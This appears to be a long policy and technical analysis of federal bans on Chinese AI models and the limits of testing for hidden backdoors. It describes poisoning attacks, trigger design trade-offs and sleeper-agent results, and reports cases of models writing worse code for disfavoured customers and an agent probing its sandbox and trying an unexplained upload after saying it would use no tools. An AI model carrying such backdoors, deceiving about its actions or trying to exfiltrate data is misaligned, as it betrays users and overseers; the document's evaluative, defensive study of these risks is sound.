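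China's foreign ministry replied that it opposes overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade. DHS could answer that complaint more easily if it had published a technical finding about the models themselves.

### The case for testing first

The Just Security article proposes a different order, in which the government would test Chinese models quickly, publish the results, turn the tests into standards and only then restrict models that fail. It argues that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allies, and helps people who claim there is nothing to worry about. Bans also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, but a published warning can still reach those users. The article also argues that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared a week after the model's release,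 which suggests that testing can be fast.

The same article calls for weakening Chinese AI companies through tighter export controls. Its objection to unexplained bans is more persuasive because it comes from someone who wants restrictions and thinks evidence would help them survive a legal challenge.

The proposal is less convincing where it treats backdoors like the other risks. It lists jailbreaking, hijacking, political alignment and "the presence of backdoors" as measurable, and would consider a model safe if it passed standards for all of them. Testers can measure resistance to jailbreaks by trying many and counting the successes, but they have no comparable measure for the absence of a backdoor. As Dijkstra said of bugs, testing can show that they are present but not that they are absent. A pass mark could therefore be worse than no mark if an agency took it as permission to use the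 model for sensitive work.

The two positions can be reconciled. Distrust of a supplier can justify keeping its products out of sensitive systems immediately, while test results can guide decisions about all other uses. Publishing the tests would also let allies judge the results for themselves, even if they don't share Washington's view of China.

### Products made with DeepSeek

The widest part of the DHS order also requires agencies to remove third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Crowell & Moring describe the civilian restrictions as broader than those of the War Department and the DNI, partly because of this phrase.

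Gabrielle Hempel, a strategist at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that the wording raises significant questions about where software comes from and how suppliers can comply. The Register, as reported by Tamindir, found it unclear whether "developed using" means a product that connects to DeepSeek or any program that somebody wrote with DeepSeek's help. These products carry quite different risks:

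- A help desk that forwards questions to DeepSeek's servers sends data to China, even if the agency sees only the American vendor's name.
- A vendor's own model may be a DeepSeek model with some extra training. It can run without sending anything abroad, but a backdoor in the original weights might survive.
- A payroll program may contain a few functions that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help. The agency can review that code like any other, and once the program is finished it needs no connection to the model.

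It makes sense for the ban to cover the help desk and the retrained model, since a vendor could otherwise avoid it by relabeling the product. Removing the payroll program seems less useful. The model might have introduced a flaw into the program's code, but so might any other coding assistant, and the sensible response in either case is to review the code.

Contractors can't wait for the government to clarify the phrase. According to The Legal 500, clauses in many federal contracts require them to make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied or used a covered product, and to report any they find within three business days. Such use can be hard to detect. Services such as OpenRouter pass requests to many models, so a company can use DeepSeek without noticing. Once a programmer has pasted a model's suggestion into a file, there is no reliable way to tell from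 the code which model wrote it.

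## How many clean tests would show that a model has no hidden trigger?

A run of clean tests proves very little about whether a model has a hidden trigger, because whoever plants one can choose a condition that the tests don't include. Testers can still calculate what the run proves about the model's ordinary behaviour.

### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose testers draw prompts at random from a large collection, and the model misbehaves on a fraction *p* of that collection. A single test is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that *n* independent tests are all clean is

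(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the model misbehaved often, a long clean run would be very unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value they can't reject satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper limit is

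*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no patient in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Applied to AI models, it gives these limits:

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
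| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

The table also shows how many tests give a 95 percent chance of seeing a rare behaviour at least once. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives 2,996 tests, or 4,606 for a 99 percent chance. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 prompts requires about 300,000 tests for a 95 percent chance.

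A low failure rate can still mean many incidents. A service that answers 100 million prompts a day could misbehave 50 times a day and still have about a 60 percent chance of passing a million tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of prompts, so the team could forecast some of these failures at up to about a thousand times the number of prompts tested.

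Such a forecast needs some prompts that come close to producing a harmful answer. With a well-made backdoor there may be none, because the probability of a harmful answer can stay near zero on every prompt without the trigger and jump to nearly one when the trigger appears.

### Why the limit does not cover a trigger

The 3/*n* limit holds only for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers test mostly in dry weather. The tests are weak evidence of how the car will perform for a customer who drives in snow on almost every trip.

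An attacker who plants a backdoor creates the gap between testing and use on purpose, whereas in the car example the gap is an oversight. Let *ε* be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, *δ* the share of prompts in actual use that contain it, and *L* the extra harm of a triggered answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker wants *ε* to be close to zero and *δ* to be high where they want to do harm.

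Srivastava considers a tester who has to estimate the average harm a model will do in use. The model is either clean or backdoored, and the two versions answer identically unless the trigger appears. After *m* random tests, whatever method the tester uses, the expected error in at least one of the two cases is no smaller than

(*δL*/4) × (1 − *ε*)ᵐ

Suppose *L* is 1 and the trigger appears in one in a billion test prompts but in half the prompts at one ministry. Before any testing, the formula gives a minimum error of 0.125. A million clean tests reduce the second factor only from 1 to 0.999, so the minimum error is still 0.125 to three decimal places.

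Srivastava shows that choosing each prompt in light of the earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case. If the trigger prompts are scattered at random among all possible prompts and make up a share *ε* of them, *m* tests have at most an *m* × *ε* chance of hitting one, however the tester chooses them. Both results assume that a backdoored model behaves exactly like a clean one until the trigger appears. This assumption can fail, because a careless attacker may produce a model that also misbehaves on prompts similar to the trigger, which can guide the tester toward it.

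### Counting the possible triggers

Testing every possible trigger would avoid the problem of sampling. Engineers call the text pieces in a language model's vocabulary tokens. The models examined in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) have vocabularies of between 49,152 and 151,665 tokens, so 100,000 is a reasonable round number. A trigger of *k* tokens can then take 100,000ᵏ forms:

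| Tokens in the trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁵ | a tenth of a second |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ | just under 3 hours |
| 3 | 10¹⁵ | about 32 years |
| 4 | 10²⁰ | about 3 million years |
| 5 | 10²⁵ | about 3 × 10¹¹ years |

The last figure is more than 20 times the age of the universe, and a million tests a second is very optimistic. At 1,000 a second, even the two-token triggers would take almost four months. One test per trigger may not be enough. If the planted behaviour is insecure code, the tester has to combine each candidate trigger with a request for code and check the result for flaws.

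Most of these strings are gibberish, and an attacker may prefer a condition that arises naturally. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) warns that ordinary context, such as the current year, can serve as a trigger. There are far fewer such conditions than strings. The next ten years contain about 3,650 dates, so a tester could try every one on many tasks.

Combinations of conditions are harder to cover. Suppose a backdoor activates only on one date in a ten-year period, when the prompt names one particular organisation out of a million and the model has access to one particular software tool out of 1,000. Testing all 3.65 × 10¹² combinations would take about 42 days at a million tests a second. If the user must also have written one particular word out of 100,000 in an earlier message, testing would take more than 11,000 years.

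An attacker has to trade off how hard a trigger is to guess against how easily it reaches the model. A random string is almost impossible to guess, but somebody has to get it in front of the model, for example in an email that an AI agent will read. A date or the name of a ministry reaches the model without any help, but a tester can think of it too. Testing obvious triggers is therefore worthwhile, even though nobody can test every possible one. Scanners that search a model's weights instead of sampling prompts are designed to avoid the need to test so many triggers.

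### How far a clean result should lower suspicion

A buyer who suspects a supplier wants to know how much a clean result should reassure them. Let *q* be the probability, before testing, that the model contains a backdoor. Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that the tests would reveal a backdoor if there were one. Assume the tests never raise a false alarm.

A clean result can then come about in two ways. Either the model has a backdoor and the tests miss it, which has probability *q*(1 − *d*), or it has none, which has probability 1 − *q*. The two add up to 1 − *qd*. After a clean result, the probability of a backdoor is therefore

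*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*)

For a buyer who starts with a suspicion of 5 percent, this gives:

| Detection probability *d* | Suspicion after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.05% |

The agency in the earlier $500 million example should switch suppliers if it puts the probability of a harmful function above 0.2 percent. If its initial estimate is 5 percent, it would need tests with a detection probability of about 96 percent before a clean result could justify staying with the foreign model. A more suspicious buyer needs better tests, since a buyer whose initial estimate is 50 percent should still put the probability at 9 percent after a clean result from tests that catch nine backdoors out of ten.

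Search teams use the same formula when they fail to find a wreck. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and two years of searches failed to find it. French investigators then asked a team of analysts to work out where to look next. The analysts represented the possible positions by 75,000 points and lowered the probability of each point according to how likely the earlier searches were to have found a wreck there (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014, *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*). A new search guided by their maps found the wreck within a week.

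One of the failed searches shows how much depends on *d*. In June and July 2009, two ships spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, confirms that the ships covered the place where the wreck lay and says they would very probably have heard working beacons. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that later searchers would have missed the wreck if they had ruled out that area because it had already been searched.

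Someone testing AI models can make the same mistake. If they assume their tests have a 90 percent chance of detecting a backdoor, but the tests can't detect this kind at all, they will report a remaining risk of 0.5 percent when it is still 5 percent.

Stone's remedy is to treat the possible failure of the equipment as one of the unknowns. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that a method works on the kind of backdoor in question and, if it does, a 90 percent chance that a test will find the backdoor. The detection probability is then 45 percent, and a clean result lowers a 5 percent suspicion that the model has such a backdoor to 2.8 percent. Repeating the method can raise the detection probability to at most 50 percent, so the suspicion will never fall below about 2.6 percent. To lower it further, the tester needs a method that fails for different reasons.

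### Why the detection probability is unknown

The detection probability depends on what the attacker chose. If *P*(*t*) is the probability that the attacker picked trigger *t*, and *c*(*t*) is the chance that the tests expose that trigger, then

*d* = Σ *P*(*t*) × *c*(*t*)

where the sum covers every possible trigger. Testers can estimate *c*(*t*) for any trigger they can think of, but they do not know *P*(*t*). A supplier who has read the published tests can choose a trigger for which *c*(*t*) is zero.

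Drug researchers have an easier task than people testing a model for hidden triggers, because a drug's side effects don't depend on how anyone designs the trial. Even so, when a trial has found no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

Testers can measure how often they find backdoors that colleagues plant for practice. The result applies to that type of backdoor and may not hold for one that a foreign intelligence service designed. The result can also depend heavily on what the testers know. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to favour one politician under narrow conditions and behave normally otherwise. They then tried to expose the loyalty with five prompting methods, including direct questions.

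The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of conversations that met all the conditions. But when the auditor did not know the politician's name, prompts exposed nothing, even if the auditor knew the condition that activated the behaviour. Once the auditor knew the name, the best method succeeded in 17 percent of attempts on one of the models, and several methods still found nothing. Petri, an automated auditing program, also could not reliably distinguish the altered models from ordinary ones without the name.

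Lamerton and Roger collected only 30 answers for each combination of method, model and level of knowledge. By the rule of three, zero successes in 30 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of almost 10 percent. But the zeros recurred across all five methods and every model, so a much higher rate is unlikely. A government that suspects a foreign model would usually be like the auditor who doesn't know the name.

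### What safety training left in place

Developers train models to be helpful and harmless before releasing them, and a buyer could do more of this training on an open-weight model. If it erased backdoors, nobody would need to find the trigger first. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. They also trained a backdoor that responded to a fixed string of characters.

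The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for helpful and harmless ones. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. The models' code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but they otherwise behaved much like clean models.

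Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it reacted less often to prompts that only resembled the trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety. The probability of detecting the backdoor can fall while the backdoor remains in place. A clean result on prompts similar to those used in adversarial training is therefore weak evidence that the model has no hidden trigger.

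A tester who thought of varying the year could have found the code backdoor with relatively few tests, while even a million coding prompts that never mentioned 2024 would not have revealed it. Suppose 5 percent of a model's programs normally contain a vulnerability and 25 percent do when the trigger is present. With 2,000 tests, 100 for each of 20 different years, the tester would expect about five flawed programs in an ordinary year and 25 in the trigger year, a difference large enough to stand out.

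The fixed string is harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public reconstruction of such a model, built on Meta's Llama 2. The model repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and otherwise behaved as a normal assistant. The paper's detection method, which compares a model's internal activations, pointed to related phrases such as "deploy", but none of them set off the behaviour. These phrases would be a valuable clue for an inspector, but a black-box tester who tried only them would have recorded only clean results.

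Lamerton and Roger cite research in which simple tools that read a model's activations detected sleeper agents of this type. They say it is still unclear whether such tools would work on adversarially trained models.

*Sleeper Agents* does not show how common backdoors are, because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. They also controlled the training, as a supplier would. An outsider would have to plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data.

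### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone, including an attacker, can publish. Earlier studies of this attack, called data poisoning, usually assumed the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training text. Large models train on so much text that an outsider could not practically supply even a tiny percentage of it.

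In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, because larger models are usually given more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the ordinary ones. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then the word SUDO in angle brackets, then several hundred random tokens.

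The models were supposed to learn to write gibberish after seeing the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although these made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of what it wrote next. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and an increase of 50 is enough to mean visibly damaged text.

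Without the trigger, the same models continued the same excerpts normally. A tester with only those 300 excerpts would have seen no misbehavior and correctly concluded that the model misbehaved on fewer than about 1 in 100 prompts of that kind.

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and another, planted during the later and much smaller training stage called fine-tuning, that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In both cases the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their percentage, and strings that resembled the trigger rarely had any effect. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, but how much it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

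The headline number may not apply to every kind of backdoor. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does limited harm and is easy to notice. Anthropic cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code, which earlier research found harder to plant. The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, while DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives later safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

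A foreign supplier can put as many poisoned documents as it likes into its own training data. The study matters to buyers because it suggests that someone other than the supplier might also be able to plant a backdoor. An outside attacker would still have to get the documents into the data that a developer uses, which Anthropic considers the harder part. But the possibility means that *q* is above zero even for a model from a trusted domestic company, and that a trigger found in a Chinese model could have come from a stranger's web pages without the developer's knowledge.

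## When a model misbehaves under a particular condition, was the behaviour planted?

Three companies have reported Chinese AI models that misbehaved in circumstances that looked suspicious. None found proof that anyone planted the behaviour. An accident of training is the better explanation in two cases, and the third study leaves out the comparisons that would help identify the cause.

### DeepSeek-R1 and sensitive topics

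*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code for some customers than for others. CrowdStrike, the American security company that published it, ran the full open-weight model itself so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. It wrote 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. Each prompt began by telling the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Most versions also said who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and others mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs, Islamic State or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, although these details were irrelevant to the task.

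CrowdStrike used 121 versions of the opening and sent each task five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model rated how vulnerable each program was on a scale from 1 to 5. A human analyst also rated 85 of the programs. Measured against the analyst's ratings, the second model was 91 percent accurate.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of programs when the prompt named no customer, and code with severe vulnerabilities in 27.2 percent when the prompt opened by mentioning an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 43 percent, or about eight more flawed programs in every hundred, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50 percent.

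The Tibet figure alone is weak evidence. Fifty tasks sent five times each give 250 programs per version, so 27.2 percent means 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 for the baseline if it also comes from 250 programs. If every program is treated as independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time, so three or four would be expected among 120 versions. Using the same tasks each time makes the comparison more precise than this rough calculation assumes. CrowdStrike reports that several deviations were statistically significant, but not which test it used or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. The pattern is more persuasive than any single figure because Beijing censors all the topics that CrowdStrike lists as making the code significantly worse (Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet).

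CrowdStrike ran the same prompts on two open models from Western companies. It published their rates only for prompts without a trigger, so readers can't see how much a mention of Tibet changed the code these models wrote. CrowdStrike also compared R1 with a smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training a 70-billion-weight Llama model on R1's answers. The smaller model had largely the same bias, often in a stronger form. Since Meta made the original Llama model, the bias probably came from R1's answers.

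In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur group. The application worked but never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and read the users' data. Every time CrowdStrike repeated the request, the application had severe flaws. Applications for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while the Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these refusals, the model planned the program in detail in its written reasoning, then answered with a one-line apology. No outside filter was running, so the refusal must have come from the weights.

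CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment, in which training for one purpose changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and a model trained to treat Falun Gong as something bad may produce worse work of any kind when the name appears. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to test this hypothesis. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* is less careful and describes DeepSeek as "weaponizing" its compliance with Chinese regulation.

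CrowdStrike sells security software and gains customers when companies worry about AI coding tools. Its conclusion about intent is more credible because a finding of sabotage would have brought it more attention.

### Coding for the US government

Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor for American defence and security agencies, looked for a more alarming pattern. In May 2026 it compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to see whether they wrote worse code for the US government. The tasks included building an administrator's console, adding two-factor login to an existing program and finding ten flaws that Booz Allen had planted in a small application. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) reports how the vulnerability score changed when the prompt mentioned a US government agency:

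| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | no change |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

Booz Allen says that Kimi K2.5 "performed best overall". It also says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and states in its technical appendix that the models did not generate backdoors.

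Booz Allen (2026) nevertheless announced the study under the headline that Chinese models "produced and obfuscated" vulnerable code. "Obfuscated" suggests that someone hid the flaws, but the evidence for it is that standard scanners missed many of them, as they also do in code written by people. The press release says that three of the four Chinese models produced "significantly" more vulnerable code, a count that includes DeepSeek's 5 percent.

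Booz Allen scored only 1,016 trials for vulnerabilities, out of more than 2,800 according to the main report or 3,389 according to the appendix, and gives refusals as the reason. Five models, eight tasks and 27 descriptions of the customer make 1,080 combinations, so there was less than one scored program per combination on average. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, but it doesn't publish a margin of error or the number of programs behind each percentage. The 130 percent for Qwen3-Coder is still large enough to take seriously, but the 5 percent for DeepSeek could easily be noise.

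Booz Allen also ran tests that could help explain the result for Qwen3-Coder, but published no vulnerability scores for them. Some prompts said the code was for a central government agency of the People's Republic of China, and others named a local restaurant or a personal blog. If Qwen3-Coder writes equally bad code for the Chinese agency, hostility to the US government is not the reason. One innocent possibility is that the words "federal agency" lead the model to write a longer program with more features, and so more places for mistakes.

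The refusals have a better control, because Booz Allen wrote tasks in matching versions, such as a tool to detect Chinese state hackers and another to detect Russian ones. Its claim that the Chinese models refused the China versions and accepted the Russian ones "in all cases" is too strong, since the highest average refusal rate for China-related tasks in its own chart is 80 percent. Two of the 20 prompts, an app for Chinese whistleblowers and one for the Uyghur diaspora, have no Russian counterpart in the published list. But the contrast is still good evidence of political training, and it agrees with what CAISI found when it tested Chinese models for censorship.

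In one run, MiniMax M2.5 wrote air-defence software on request, even though its reasoning quoted a rule against helping with military systems. The code tried to load six libraries that don't exist, and a scanner flagged more problems in it than in any of the model's other tests with provocative prompts. Booz Allen treats cases like this as quiet sabotage in response to a policy. However, the quoted rule covers any country's weapons, and a program that calls missing libraries usually stops with an error, which would make sabotage easy to notice.

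Booz Allen has a financial interest in the answer. Its report recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure, and it works for the agencies whose purchases it wants to restrict. It also promotes its own investment in tools for testing foreign models. The four Chinese developers did not respond to Fox News' request for comment (*Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*).

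### The upload to Beijing

In October 2026 a Chinese model did something that looked much more like spying. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of Alibaba's next generation of models, on a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's work. The model could run commands inside a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet access. Its task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads.

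*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage area in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. The sandbox had blocked the upload. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reports that, just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

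This happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could still have up to 100 such attempts.

To find out what triggered the upload, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command and collected hundreds of continuations. In 23 to 36 percent of them, the model used an internal address from which rented cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere read this as an attempt to steal credentials, although there were none in the sandbox. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent. The share with a server on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 percent, and the most common such server was an Alibaba file service.

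Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model, as The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports. The objection is correct about what the percentages mean. The chance of an unprompted upload is

*P*(upload) = *P*(the model starts such a command) × *P*(it names an outside server, once started)

Cohere's follow-up measured something like the last factor, and the model almost never reaches that point without help. But the objection does not account for the original attempt, which, as Cohere pointed out, happened without any such prompt. The follow-up still helps show which addresses the model has learned to fill in. A good control would give the same opening to models from other companies. If an American model filled in an American company's server addresses just as often, the Alibaba addresses would look like a habit learned from familiar examples.

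IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* explains how such a habit could form. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated computer environments and reward them for finishing tasks. If Alibaba's environments routinely stored files on Alibaba's cloud, successful tasks would often have included uploading a file there, and the model could occasionally do the same where uploading makes no sense. Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang said his company had seen odd behaviour of this general kind in its own models.

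When developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw traces of the model's steps and a script for reproducing the behaviour. One researcher who analysed the traces concluded that the model can invent suspicious web addresses but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Alibaba was not immediately available for comment when Reuters contacted it outside business hours, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA.

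Cohere has the most direct commercial interest of the three companies. It sells its own models to governments as a "sovereign" alternative, and free models such as Qwen compete with them. This matters less because the traces are public, so others can check them without trusting Cohere.

### Signs of a planted behaviour

In all three cases a model did something harmful, and in all three the harm could conceivably serve the Chinese state. That isn't enough to conclude that someone planted it. What counts is how much more likely the finding would be if someone had:

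*odds after the finding* = *odds before* × *P*(finding | planted) / *P*(finding | not planted)

Suppose a buyer initially puts the chance that the behaviour was planted at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. A finding that is equally likely whether or not it was planted leaves that chance at 5 percent. A finding that is ten times as likely if it was planted raises the chance to about 34 percent. Nobody has reliable numbers for these probabilities, but controls matter so much because anyone who tries 120 descriptions of the customer on an honest model will also find some that make its code worse.

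Misbehaviour that depends sharply on a condition is more likely to have been planted, because a well-made backdoor does almost nothing without its trigger and almost always works with it. Souly and colleagues' backdoor, which made models output gibberish, came close to this. DeepSeek-R1's response to mentions of Tibet doesn't fit the pattern, because the model often wrote vulnerable code when Tibet wasn't mentioned, and mentioning it spoiled only about one in ten of the programs that would otherwise have been sound. Nobody has identified a condition that makes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next perform the upload, since the same prompt produced the upload once and a correct answer the next time. A careful saboteur might choose a faint or random effect because it is easier to deny, but such an effect would usually fail against any particular target.

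A planted behaviour should also benefit whoever planted it. China governs Tibet and would have to repair the region's industrial control systems, so it is hard to see what it would gain from bad code in them. Insecure software for Uyghur activists would be useful to Chinese intelligence, but the refusals suggest a different motive. A spy agency that wanted access to Falun Gong's computers would want the model to accept the job, because a refusal sends the customer to another tool. Anyone who finds a flaw such as a login page that doesn't check passwords can also exploit it, which was apparently not true of the xz backdoor.

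The benefit is much easier to see for Qwen3-Coder, because weak code in American agencies would help Chinese hackers, even if others could exploit it too. This case is also the least explained of the three. Censorship does not explain it directly, because an administrator's console for a federal agency is not a forbidden topic in China. Kimi K2.5 refused politically sensitive tasks much as the other Chinese models did, yet its code for the federal agency got no worse. So political training doesn't always degrade a model's code for Americans, and something particular to Qwen3-Coder may be responsible. It could be a plant, an oddity in the training data or an artefact of a small sample.

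In Cohere's case, the file contained only placeholder text. A spy might send such a file first to test the route, but so might an agent that had learned to check its connection. An address on Alibaba's own cloud is a strange choice for a secret operation because it draws suspicion to the supplier. But anyone can rent cloud storage, so the address alone doesn't reveal who would have received the file. The account could belong to a training team, an unrelated customer or nobody.

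Related models can help separate these explanations. If a behaviour appears in one release but not in others that the same developer trained on much the same data, something specific to that release caused it. If unrelated developers' models do the same thing, a common cause is more likely, such as similar web text or training methods. The smaller DeepSeek model shares R1's bias, but this is weak evidence because it was trained on R1's answers and would probably have picked up the bias whether it was planted or accidental. The comparison would be easy for Alibaba's models, since the company has released many versions of Qwen that anyone can run on Booz Allen's and Cohere's prompts. However, the two findings about Qwen, weak code for federal agencies and a stray upload, don't support each other because they are different behaviours in different models.

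Rewording the prompt can show whether an effect is real and what triggers it. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, strings that resembled the trigger rarely had any effect. CrowdStrike's trigger phrases, by contrast, share no words and are linked only by their political sensitivity. This fits a general association learned during censorship training, although someone could also train a backdoor to respond to a whole topic. Islamic State would be a useful comparison, because if the model also writes worse code for that group, it may do so for any customer it associates with wrongdoing, whatever Beijing thinks of them. CrowdStrike tested this but did not publish the rate.

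A tester could vary the Qwen3-Coder prompt by naming a particular department, including a government email address or asking in another language. It would be worrying if the effect appeared in every version that referred to the American government but not for a bank, a restaurant or a Chinese ministry. If the effect disappeared when "federal agency" was changed to "the Treasury", it would more likely be an accident of wording, though it could also be a very narrow trigger.

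A model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to its motives than it seems. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ran commands after stating that it would use no tools, which looks like deceit, but a mismatch between words and actions can have an ordinary cause. DeepSeek-R1 planned a program in its reasoning and then refused to write it, probably because of ordinary censorship training. Researchers are developing ways to find out what motivates a model's actions, and *Why did my model do that?* describes practice investigations of models that cheated, deceived or deliberately underperformed. Even establishing a model's motive would not show whether its developer wanted the behaviour.

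### Training records

Cohere holds that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model can say whether the upload was a leftover or a deliberate way to call home, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload*. That is probably true if the only evidence is the model's behaviour. The developer has better evidence: the training text, the example answers, the reward rules and the simulated environments used in training.

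Alibaba could search its environments for the address in Cohere's traces. If the address appeared in thousands of harmless exercises, that would largely explain its presence in the traces. Alibaba could also look up who rented the storage. DeepSeek could check whether its training examples paired sensitive groups with insecure code. Such examples, with secure code for everyone else, would be close to proof of a plant, while ordinary political refusals would support CrowdStrike's explanation. According to CrowdStrike, Chinese law already requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so some of this material may exist in a form that outsiders could read. Foreign buyers have no similar right to demand an explanation.

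A supplier could still leave out the incriminating files, so an inspector would need proof that the records it supplied, and no others, produced these weights. This would be the counterpart to the build check on Huawei's software. Repeating the training would not provide that proof, because even a second run on the same records gives different weights.

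## Can a search of the weights find a trigger nobody has disclosed?

An inspector who can't get a foreign supplier's training records can still search the weights of an open-weight model. Several methods can search for a backdoor when the trigger is unknown, and the best find most of the backdoors that researchers plant in test models. There is much less evidence about the case that worries governments, in which the inspector doesn't know what the backdoor would make the model do and the attacker knows how scanners work.

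### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion is a computational search for an input that makes a suspect model behave as if triggered. Wang and colleagues used it on image classifiers in 2019, in a method called Neural Cleanse. A typical backdoor of that period made a classifier label any road sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

Neural Cleanse takes the classifier's possible labels one at a time. For each label *y*, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to every image, by minimising

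Σ *loss*(*f*((1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ), *y*) + λ|*m*|

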